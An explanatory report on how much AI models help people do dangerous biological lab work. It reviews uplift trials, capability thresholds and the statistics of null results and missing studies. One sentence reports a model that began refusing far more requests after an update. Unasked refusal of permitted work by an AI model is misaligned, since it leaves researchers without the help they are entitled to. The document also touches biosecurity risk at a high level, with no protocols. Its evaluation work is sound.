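# Missing laboratory evidence and precaution in judging catastrophic biological risk from AI

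## What a wet-lab test would show and why most have not been run

Artificial intelligence could make a biological catastrophe more likely by helping people do laboratory biology they cannot do today. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain experiments, find faults in them and plan new ones. This help is just as useful for starting an epidemic as for developing a vaccine. AI developers and government institutes therefore test models for dangerous biological abilities, and they do nearly all of this testing on computers.

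In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to an essay on laboratory trials by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. There is far less evidence about physical laboratory work. A handful of studies have put beginners in a laboratory with and without an AI model, and only one was large. No published study has done the same with trained biologists. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the large trial, makes the comparison that someone who has memorised the driver's manual may still be a poor driver.

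### Wet-lab evidence, uplift and thresholds

Wet-lab evidence comes from physical biology experiments done by people or machines. In silico evidence comes from work done only on a computer or on paper. A test about laboratory work can still be in silico. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks but do not carry out the experiments.

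Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with only the internet or other ordinary resources. In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a common three-day laboratory task to ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. That is an uplift of 40 percentage points, or a threefold increase, but ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if AI made no difference, three or more of the four successes would fall in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues call what they set out to measure "real uplift", to distinguish it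 from the knowledge-based uplift that written exercises measure.

Novices in these studies have little or no hands-on laboratory experience. The large trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. Experts usually have a doctorate in biology and have worked in a laboratory. Much of the difference between them is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready for the next step.

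People who doubt that high test scores carry over to lab work usually point to tacit knowledge, but how much it matters is disputed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people did fairly basic tasks. The company saw no uplift, but the participants without AI also did surprisingly well, which hardly fits the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge stops beginners. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the large trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some failures that looked like poor lab technique were therefore caused by the AI's mistakes, several of which 2026 models no longer make.

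Developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they have said a model needs stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an association of AI companies, compared its members' thresholds as of May 2025 and found that they agreed on one. A model crosses it by significantly helping people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. The companies had not agreed on what "significantly" means or on which resources to compare against. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI used the tools of 2021. Several companies had a further threshold for helping highly trained people make new threats. Anthropic's current thresholds follow a similar division. CB-1 covers helping people with basic training make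 known weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare expertise needed to make novel ones. All of these thresholds concern what a person can do with the model's help, which a quiz score does not measure.

### Three questions and the studies that address them

People discussing biological risk from AI often don't distinguish between what a model knows, whether it helps someone do laboratory work, and whether that help makes a catastrophe more likely. Each of these questions needs a different kind of study.

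Benchmarks measure what a model knows, and a developer can run them quickly and repeat them on every new model. Written exercises with human participants also show whether people can get that knowledge out of the model and use it. In 2024 OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* reported on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, who completed written tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. It found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant. Later studies found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon, and those with its Claude 4 models scored much higher than those without. None of these exercises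 involved laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares such results with the laboratory evidence and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

A randomised controlled trial can show whether a model helps someone do laboratory work. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give both groups the same laboratory and tasks, and count who succeeds. Because only chance decides who gets the AI, a difference too large to be explained by chance was caused by the AI. Hong and colleagues ran such a trial with 153 novices over eight weeks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Access to AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks.

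No trial can show whether a catastrophe has become more likely. That also depends on how many people want to cause one, how long they persist, whether they can get materials and a place to work, and what defences they meet. Researchers here fall back on opinions and traces of behaviour:

- *Forecasts.* Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) to forecast the large trial, and then asked how its results had changed their view of biological risk.
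- *Surveys and misuse reports.* Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Some 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They also report that Anthropic had disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support such weapons. Anthropic itself did not take the cases as a sign that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

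An AI model that can control laboratory equipment may not need a skilled person to do the lab work. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments, while people designed the experiments and operated the bench. This demonstrates automation and provides little evidence about uplift, but OpenAI's highest threshold in May 2025 already covered a model that could complete the work through connected equipment with no human involved.

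The table sets out what researchers had measured and published by early December 2026.

| Who does the work | On a computer or on paper | In a physical laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model, alone or with robots | Many benchmarks, among them the 100 tasks from OpenAI | Demonstrations with people at the bench, such as *LabApprentice* |
| Novices | Large uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Trials with 8 people (Anthropic), 10 (Romero-Severson and colleagues) and 153 (Hong and colleagues) |
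| People with biological training | Mild, non-significant uplift among 50 experts and 50 students with GPT-4 (OpenAI) | No published trial |
| Anyone making an actual weapon from start to finish | Written plans only | No trial, and no acceptable way to run one |

Hong and colleagues also count a UK AI Security Institute report among the few earlier hands-on studies, all of which were very small or short.

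The most awkward gap is the lack of a trial with trained people, because some thresholds are specifically about them. The nearest thing to evidence is a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT on how scientists use AI. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the report found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The report covers ordinary use, which is a poor substitute for a controlled comparison, and working scientists have no reason to push a model towards harm. The gap is not about to close. MATS's *Active Site*, a project description from a research fellowship programme, says that Active Site expects a rich set of data from a new study in 2026, again with novices, and lists uplift for experts only among the areas under consideration.

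### Why the gaps remain

The most direct test would have volunteers try to make a working biological weapon with an AI model's help, but nobody can run it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop or produce such weapons and requires them to ban such work on their own territory. A success would also endanger the volunteers and everyone around them.

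Researchers use harmless stand-ins instead. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among the properties a test task must have. A beginner should be unable to produce anything hazardous, even by doing the task wrong. Hong and colleagues chose low-risk materials and, as a further precaution, kept their five tasks biologically unconnected. They also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. A trial like this measures how much AI helps with parts of the work, and someone then has to judge how those parts relate to the whole.

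A stand-in must also have the right difficulty. If most people succeed without AI, there is little room for AI to improve the results, and if nearly everyone fails, there are too few successes to compare. The tasks in the two small pilots were too easy. Those in the large trial were too hard, with only about 6% of participants completing all the core tasks. Finding the right level takes months because it requires pilot runs with real people.

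Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to METR. Participants spent only eight weeks in the laboratory, but before that the team had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit 153 people. Money seems to be the lesser obstacle, since the trial's cost falls between METR's estimates for two leading biology benchmarks, roughly $0.4 million and $2.9 million. METR thinks the field lacks people who can run such a trial well.

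Timing is harder to fix. Companies typically plan to release a model days or a few weeks after finishing its training, which is too soon to complete even the laboratory phase of a trial. METR's essay proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. It acknowledges that this works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release. A company can't do that once it has published a model for anyone to download.

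Models also change while a trial is being run and published. Participants in the large trial began on 26 June 2025 with systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The paper came out in February 2026, and by November Claude Opus 5.5 was controlling the robots in *LabApprentice*. Repeating a trial with newer models requires new participants, which rerunning a benchmark does not.

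A model can change without notice during a study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biosecurity and other fields. One had seen a model begin to refuse far more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in the AI group gets the new version at once, the comparison with the other group is still valid, but the result no longer applies to any single model. Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. They also worried that people in the group without AI might use it anyway, because so many everyday tools now include it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on both the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in their internet group still reported occasional use.

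Studies also cannot recruit real attackers, so they rely on students and professionals with different motives. Trained biologists are harder to recruit than novices, especially in teams. METR adds that success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure, and that research with possible harmful uses needs closer oversight. These difficulties mostly affect studies of experts, none of which have been published yet.

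Some results stay private. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees in July and August 2025, six of them on biology. Nine of the 16 had been published, four were under review, and the teams behind the other three did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Governments also hold information, some of it classified, about the plans and intentions of possible attackers. Someone may therefore have a result they have not shared, even where the table lists "No published trial."

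Developers and governments have to make decisions about models even without laboratory results. In 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training work towards a weapon, though it had not shown that the model would. Such a decision depends on whether the absence of a laboratory result should change the estimate of the risk and, separately, whether it should change what anyone does even if the estimate stays the same.

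## What missing data does and does not tell us

When people say there is no evidence that AI helps with dangerous laboratory work, they could mean that nobody has run a study, that someone ran one but did not publish it, that a study was too small to settle the question, or that a study large enough to find a serious effect did not find one. These situations justify different estimates of the risk, and only the last offers much reassurance.

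### How far each kind of gap should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new information arrives. It is simplest when written with odds, which compare the chance that a hypothesis is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimated probability of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Missing data also count as an observation, so they have a likelihood ratio.

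For example, someone might think there is a 10% chance that a new model gives novices serious help in the laboratory. If nobody has run a study, there will be no result whether or not the model helps, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%.

Suppose instead that researchers run a study with an 80% chance of detecting serious help if the model gives it (the study's statistical power) and a 5% chance of reporting serious help if the model doesn't (its false-positive rate). The study finds no effect. That result had a 20% chance if the model gives serious help and a 95% chance if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 0.21 lowers the estimate from 10% to about 2.3%. If the study had found an effect, the ratio would have been 0.80/0.05, or 16, and the estimate would have risen to 64%.

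A much smaller study might have only 20% power. It would probably find no effect even if the model gave serious help, so a null result would lower the estimate only to 8.6%.

The remaining case is a company known to have finished a study but has published nothing. Assume for simplicity that the study got the right answer, and that the company would hold back a bad result 60% of the time and a reassuring one 30% of the time. Silence is then twice as likely if the model gives serious help as if it does not, so the estimate rises to about 18%.

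| What happened | Chance of this if the model gives serious help | Chance of this if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran a study | Same | Same | 1 | 10% |
| Someone ran a study and withheld the result | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| A study with 20% power found nothing | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 8.6% |
| A study with 80% power found nothing | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 2.3% |

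Whether the 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues belongs in the third row or the fourth depends on its power.

Outsiders often don't know whether a study exists, which makes silence much less informative. If they think there is a one in four chance that the company ran one, and the other numbers stay the same, silence raises the estimate from 10% to only 10.8%. The first row also assumes that a developer's decision not to test is unrelated to how dangerous the model is. If a developer avoids a test because it fears the result, missing data is more likely when the model is dangerous, and the ratio is above 1 even though there is no result to hide.

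### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against calling a trial "negative" because its result was not statistically significant. In one of their examples, researchers compared two treatments for internal bleeding in only 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested they needed 1,800. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

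That trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference that mattered to doctors was real. With the usual 5% false-positive rate, it had the same chance if there was no difference. A non-significant result was therefore 95% likely in both cases, a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gave no evidence about whether that difference existed.

Studies that are inconclusive individually can show a clear effect when combined. Altman and Bland also described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack patients. Only five found a statistically significant effect, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Small uplift trials could be combined in the same way if they used similar tasks and models, but the existing ones mostly do not.

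The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong when a search would probably have found the thing if it were there. Someone who has looked through the fridge and seen no milk has good evidence that there is none. The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed the slogan in a 2009 article, using the example of fossils. If finding a fossil intermediate between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then searching and not finding one must be at least slight evidence that they don't, because one outcome of a search can raise the odds only if the other lowers them. The slogan is therefore false if taken literally, but it is good advice about weak searches. Fossils form so rarely that searchers would probably find nothing even if the species were related, and the evidence from an unsuccessful search may be negligible.

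Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a net with holes too wide to hold small fish. A catch of only large fish, however many it includes, is no evidence about whether the lake contains small ones. A biosecurity study of any size can likewise be unable to detect the effect it is looking for.

Amazon's large uplift study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), analysed attack plans written by 527 non-experts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some participants had an unreleased AI model and others had only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had the model. The study found no material uplift among the 139 participants assigned to biology.

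The study counted uplift as "material" only if, on at least one measure, the improvement was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and covered at least a tenth of the scale. The improvement also had to appear both when people planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Strict criteria like these make false alarms rarer but real effects easier to miss, so "no material uplift" is a weaker finding than "no uplift". The same method did find material uplift in the radiological scenario, which shows that it could detect some effects, so the biology result is still evidence about planning. But nobody carried out the plans, which Gupta and colleagues call the most fundamental limitation of their work, so the study did not measure hands-on skill.

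Meta drew a stronger conclusion from an earlier, similar study. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a test in which pairs of people had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had scientific or operational training and others had none, and some had the model while others had only the internet. Meta found no significant uplift and, after checking the results with weapons experts, judged that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely. Inferring low risk from a non-significant result is sound only if the study would probably have detected a worrying effect. Meta also analysed its two model sizes separately, and the chemical scenarios separately from the biological ones, but these analyses are of limited help because each includes fewer pairs than the whole study and therefore has less power.

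### Arguments from ignorance in both directions

An argument from ignorance treats the lack of proof for one side as proof for the other. In debates about AI and biology, some people conclude that a model is safe because nobody has shown it to be dangerous, and others conclude that it is dangerous because nobody has shown it to be safe. If there has been no study, both arguments fail because the lack of a result was equally likely whether the model is safe or dangerous. The person in the invented example has no more reason to lower their estimate from 10% to 1% than to raise it to 50%.

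Treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety can sound more scientific than treating a lack of evidence of safety as evidence of danger. *The phrase no evidence is a red flag*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces this to the way researchers test hypotheses. They start from a null hypothesis that nothing interesting is happening and reject it only if the data are surprising enough. This convention is useful for analysing a study, but it favours "no effect" before anyone has collected any data. A regulator could just as well adopt the opposite convention and require developers to prove that their models are safe. Either convention determines who has to prove their case and what happens in the meantime, but neither is evidence about the model.

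Altman and Bland questioned whether absence of evidence justified inaction when public health was at stake. Their examples included two worries current in 1995: that antimony in cot mattresses was causing sudden infant deaths, and that people could catch bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") from cattle. In 1996 the British government announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new fatal brain disease in people. In 1998 an expert group reported that it had found no support for the mattress theory. Anyone who had drawn the same conclusion from the lack of evidence in both cases would have been wrong about one of them.

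An argument from missing evidence, whether for safety or for danger, is stronger when someone has made a serious attempt to find that evidence. If many capable researchers have tried to show that a model is dangerous and failed, that is some evidence of safety. If a developer had the means and a strong motive to show that its model was safe and still has not done so, outsiders can reasonably worry more. In both cases the evidence comes from what people did and how likely it was to succeed, so it matters a great deal why the data are missing.

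### Why the reason for a gap matters

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin set out the general theory of when an analyst can safely ignore the process that made data go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook introduction to the theory, begins with the simplest case, "missing completely at random", in which every data point has the same chance of being missing. For example, if a technician drops a tray of samples, the surviving samples are still a fair selection.

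Gaps can also depend on something that the researchers recorded. For example, older participants may skip the final session more often, but researchers who know everyone's age can compare people of similar ages. This is called "missing at random", which is a confusing name because the gaps do follow a pattern. The difficult case is "missing not at random", in which the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. If participants who are failing tend to go home without handing in their work, the remaining results look too good. More careful analysis of those results will not fix this without some assumption about who left and why.

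Rubin was writing about gaps within a dataset, but the same reasoning works for whole studies that are missing.

Ethics and law rule out a full test of weapon-making whatever its result would be, so the lack of one should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. Researchers use harmless tasks instead, which are not a random sample of the tasks an attacker would face. AI might help equally with both kinds of task, but nobody has published the data needed to check.

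The cost and difficulty of a laboratory trial are also mostly unrelated to its result, since a trial is as slow and expensive for a useless model as for a dangerous one. If developers save trials for models with worrying benchmark scores, however, the models without a trial will tend to be the weaker ones. Once outsiders have taken those scores into account, they learn nothing more from the missing trial, and the result is what Rubin calls "missing at random".

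If officials classify a report because it found that AI gave serious help, its absence is a warning sign, though only to someone who knows that the report exists. When a government classifies an entire research programme before it starts, the missing data reveals nothing about the findings.

Commercial interest is the clearest reason to be suspicious of missing results. A company gains from publishing a reassuring result and may lose from publishing an alarming one, so its silence should usually raise the estimate of risk. Universities often have the opposite bias, because researchers and journals tend to prefer striking findings and null results are more likely to go unpublished. If a university laboratory is known to have run an uplift study but has not reported the results, that could therefore lower the estimate slightly. The few private studies that Paskov and colleagues heard about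 show that some results are selectively missing, but not whether those results would raise or lower the estimate.

Meta released Llama 4 for download in April 2025. The document published alongside it, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), reports "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" of whether the model could meaningfully help people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks. It gives no scores or conclusion for these weapons, although it reports that Meta found no risk of plausibly enabling a catastrophe through cyberattacks. It also doesn't mention a trial with novices, so it doesn't support the claim people sometimes make that Meta ran such a trial and withheld the numbers.

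How suspicious this should make anyone depends on how much Meta usually discloses. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company no credit for disclosing the results of its risk evaluations, or for naming any outside groups that tested the model before release. A company that discloses little about risk in general would probably not have published a reassuring result either, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. But Meta did give a reassuring verdict on cyberattacks, which raises the ratio again. A ratio slightly above 1 seems fair, well short of the doubling in the invented example.

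Meta has since become more open. In April 2026 it published chemical and biological test scores for a newer model in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, and acknowledged that it could not rule out a high risk from the model before safeguards were applied. Meta was working under a new safety framework by then, so the report reveals little about its silence a year earlier.

Outsiders would find it easier to tell innocent gaps in reported test results from suspicious ones if developers explained the gaps honestly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests. Evaluators would state whether they ran a test on earlier versions of a model without reporting it, and what legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication.

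### What the lack of a recorded attack shows

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help. People sometimes cite this as evidence that the danger is small. When something has not happened in n trials, statisticians can use the "rule of three", which puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its probability at about 3/n.

The formula comes from the chance that an event with probability p in each trial never happens in n independent trials, which is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without an event, the upper bound on p is about 1%. A higher probability is still possible, but it would produce 300 trials without an event less than 5% of the time.

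This rule is hard to apply to attacks because it is unclear what counts as a trial. The natural choice is a serious attempt to make a biological weapon with AI's help, but probably nobody outside the intelligence services has a good count of those. If there have been five attempts, all unsuccessful, the rule gives an upper bound of 60% on the chance of success. The approximation is poor for so few trials, and the exact figure is 45%, but neither is reassuring. If there have been no attempts, the rule gives no upper bound.

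A hundred million ordinary users without an attack gives an upper bound of three attacks per hundred million users. That makes the risk look far lower, but almost none of those users wanted to attack anyone. If a hundred million more people use the models next year, the same bound allows for three attacks among them. This holds for any unit, because multiplying 3/n by another n trials always gives three.

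The rule also assumes that the probability stays the same across trials, that the trials are independent, and that someone would notice the event. All three assumptions are doubtful here. A failed or successful attempt with a 2024 model is weak evidence of how likely an attempt with a 2026 model is to succeed. Different attackers may use the same model, so if it can help one, it can probably help others. Investigators might fail to discover that an attacker had used AI.

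When attempts are rare, a few years without a successful attack are only weak evidence that AI gives no serious help. Suppose that people make one serious attempt every ten years on average, and that 10% of attempts succeed without serious help from AI and 30% succeed with it. The chance of three years without a successful attack is then about 97% if AI gives no serious help and 91% if it does. The likelihood ratio is 0.94, so by Bayes' rule three such years would lower a 10% estimate of the probability that AI gives serious help to about 9.5%. A successful attack in those three years would have raised the estimate to about 24%, so an attack would be much stronger evidence than the absence of one, as with Sober's fossils.

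Some philosophers think this kind of calculation leaves out part of how scientists use missing evidence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer notes that researchers who study the Earth's distant past often argue from missing evidence even when they would not have expected to find any. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions that connect a theory to what they can observe. For attacks, those assumptions concern how many people have tried, what stopped them, and whether anyone would have noticed the use of AI. On Brewer's view, the clean record is useful mainly as a starting point for investigating them, which is consistent with how little it changes the estimate.

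### The weight of evidence behind a probability

Two people can give the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a probability from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can raise or lower a probability or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Keynes admitted that he was unsure how important the idea was.

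Two researchers can give the same estimate of the chance that the next novice will finish a laboratory task with AI's help, even if one has much more evidence. Suppose one has watched ten novices try and one succeed, while the other has watched a hundred try and ten succeed. Both estimate 10%. If the next novice succeeds, the first researcher's estimate rises to 2 out of 11, or 18%, while the second's rises to 11 out of 101, or about 11%. The first researcher therefore had much less reason to expect the original estimate to last.

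A missing study doesn't change the probability or add to the evidence behind it. The 10% in the first invented example could be a careful judgement or little more than a guess, and you can't tell which from the number. It is not stable, since one good study would move it to either 2.3% or 64%.

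## The largest laboratory trial and what its null result shows

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to a study that could greatly change such an estimate. Only nine of its 153 participants completed the core tasks, so its null result is much weaker evidence than the designers had planned for.

### How the trial worked

A statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks, beginning with a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and ending with a measurement exercise. The three core tasks represent stages in making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

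Staff told participants what to produce, but participants had to find their own methods and pick out what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked, but couldn't email or message outsiders for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so those filters can't explain the null result.

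The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759. Because the team tested only for a benefit from AI, this means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
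|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Final measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as having failed. Leaving them out barely changed the main comparison.

### How much the null result is worth

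Based on pilot runs, the designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 150 participants would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Outside forecasters expected lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high. With so few successes, chance plays a large part in the result. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant difference.

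Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the success rate they had observed in the internet group. They expressed the possible benefit of AI as an odds ratio, the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. The designers had expected a ratio of about 2.9. The trial had about 73% power to detect a ratio of 3, but only 36% power to detect a ratio of 2.

If AI doubled the odds of success, the trial had a 64% chance of producing a non-significant result. If AI made no difference, that chance was 95%. The result was therefore about 1.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If AI tripled the odds, the chance of a non-significant result was 27%, so the ratio is 3.5. Someone who started with a 10% estimate that AI doubled the odds, and otherwise thought it made no difference, should lower that estimate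 only to 7%. If the 10% estimate was instead for a tripling, it should fall to about 3%.

The "not significant" verdict leaves out useful information, because it would have been the same if 12 people with AI had succeeded instead of four. The split of the nine successes, four with AI and five without, is stronger evidence. The chance of exactly that split is 25% if AI made no difference, about 10.5% if it doubled the odds of success, and 4% if it tripled them. The result therefore favors no effect over a doubling by a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, and over a tripling by about 6.

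| Effect of AI on the odds of success | Success rate with AI, if 6.6% succeed without it | Evidence against it from "not significant" | Evidence against it from the actual split | A 10% estimate falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 12% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 4.4% |
| Tripled | 17% | 3.5 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 1.8% |

The confidence interval shows the same thing and doesn't require choosing an effect in advance. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Tripling the odds of success would make the rate about 2.65 times as high, just outside the interval, and doubling them would make it about 1.9 times as high, well inside it. The same nonsignificant result can therefore give a good deal of reassurance to someone who would worry only about a fivefold increase, but not much to someone who would worry about a doubling.

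The trial looks more decisive in percentage points. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, so it excludes the gain of more than 20 points that the designers had expected. But a gain in percentage points depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. If hardly anyone can complete a task, even a large relative improvement adds only a few points.

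Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, was 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit happens to be the same as in the simpler comparison. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

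This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the team turned to it only after low completion rates had weakened the main analysis, and it extrapolates from five tasks to untested ones. It also estimates the effect on one task, whereas making a weapon would take many. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make completing all three 2.9 times as likely. The trial gives little sign of this compounding, since the same model's estimate for completing the three core tasks together was only 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

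### Signs of faster progress

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), but people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded, a significant difference (P = 0.025).

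Each of these findings calls for some caution. The team tested several tasks without adjusting for multiple comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one result looks significant by luck. Also, when the analysis includes only people who kept attending, the randomly assigned groups may no longer be comparable, because access to AI may have affected who stayed.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step and a group that gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead. A model of how far people got in each task gave a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

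AI therefore probably helped novices to start the tasks and get further in them, though not necessarily to finish. With more time, the people who had got further might have completed the tasks, revealing an uplift that eight weeks was too short to show, or the internet group might have caught up. Only a longer trial could distinguish these possibilities.

The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation. It isn't conclusive, since people who are struggling may ask for more help.

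During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach practical technique better than reading text.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The models scored highly on tests, but novices had few successes in the laboratory. For the DNA task, the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND undermines the obvious explanation that novices lacked the practical skill to apply the models' knowledge. Before the physical work, participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

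In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials for this task, and 56 requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so it looked as though the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked participants' laboratory notebooks and found that many of those 56 had requested several components, only some of which were correct. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right combination with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate in the physical part of the task could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of the 21% (12 of 56) that the original figures implied.

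The models often gave wrong advice, so some participants followed plans that could not have worked however skilled they were. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models avoid several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts.

None of this shows that AI gave uplift. In the internet group, 14 people succeeded at the DNA task, two more than in the AI group. The 41% figure covers only people with AI, so it can't show whether they did better in the laboratory than people without it. Not everyone who received wrong advice would have succeeded with good advice, because those who made a workable choice may also have been more careful in their laboratory work.

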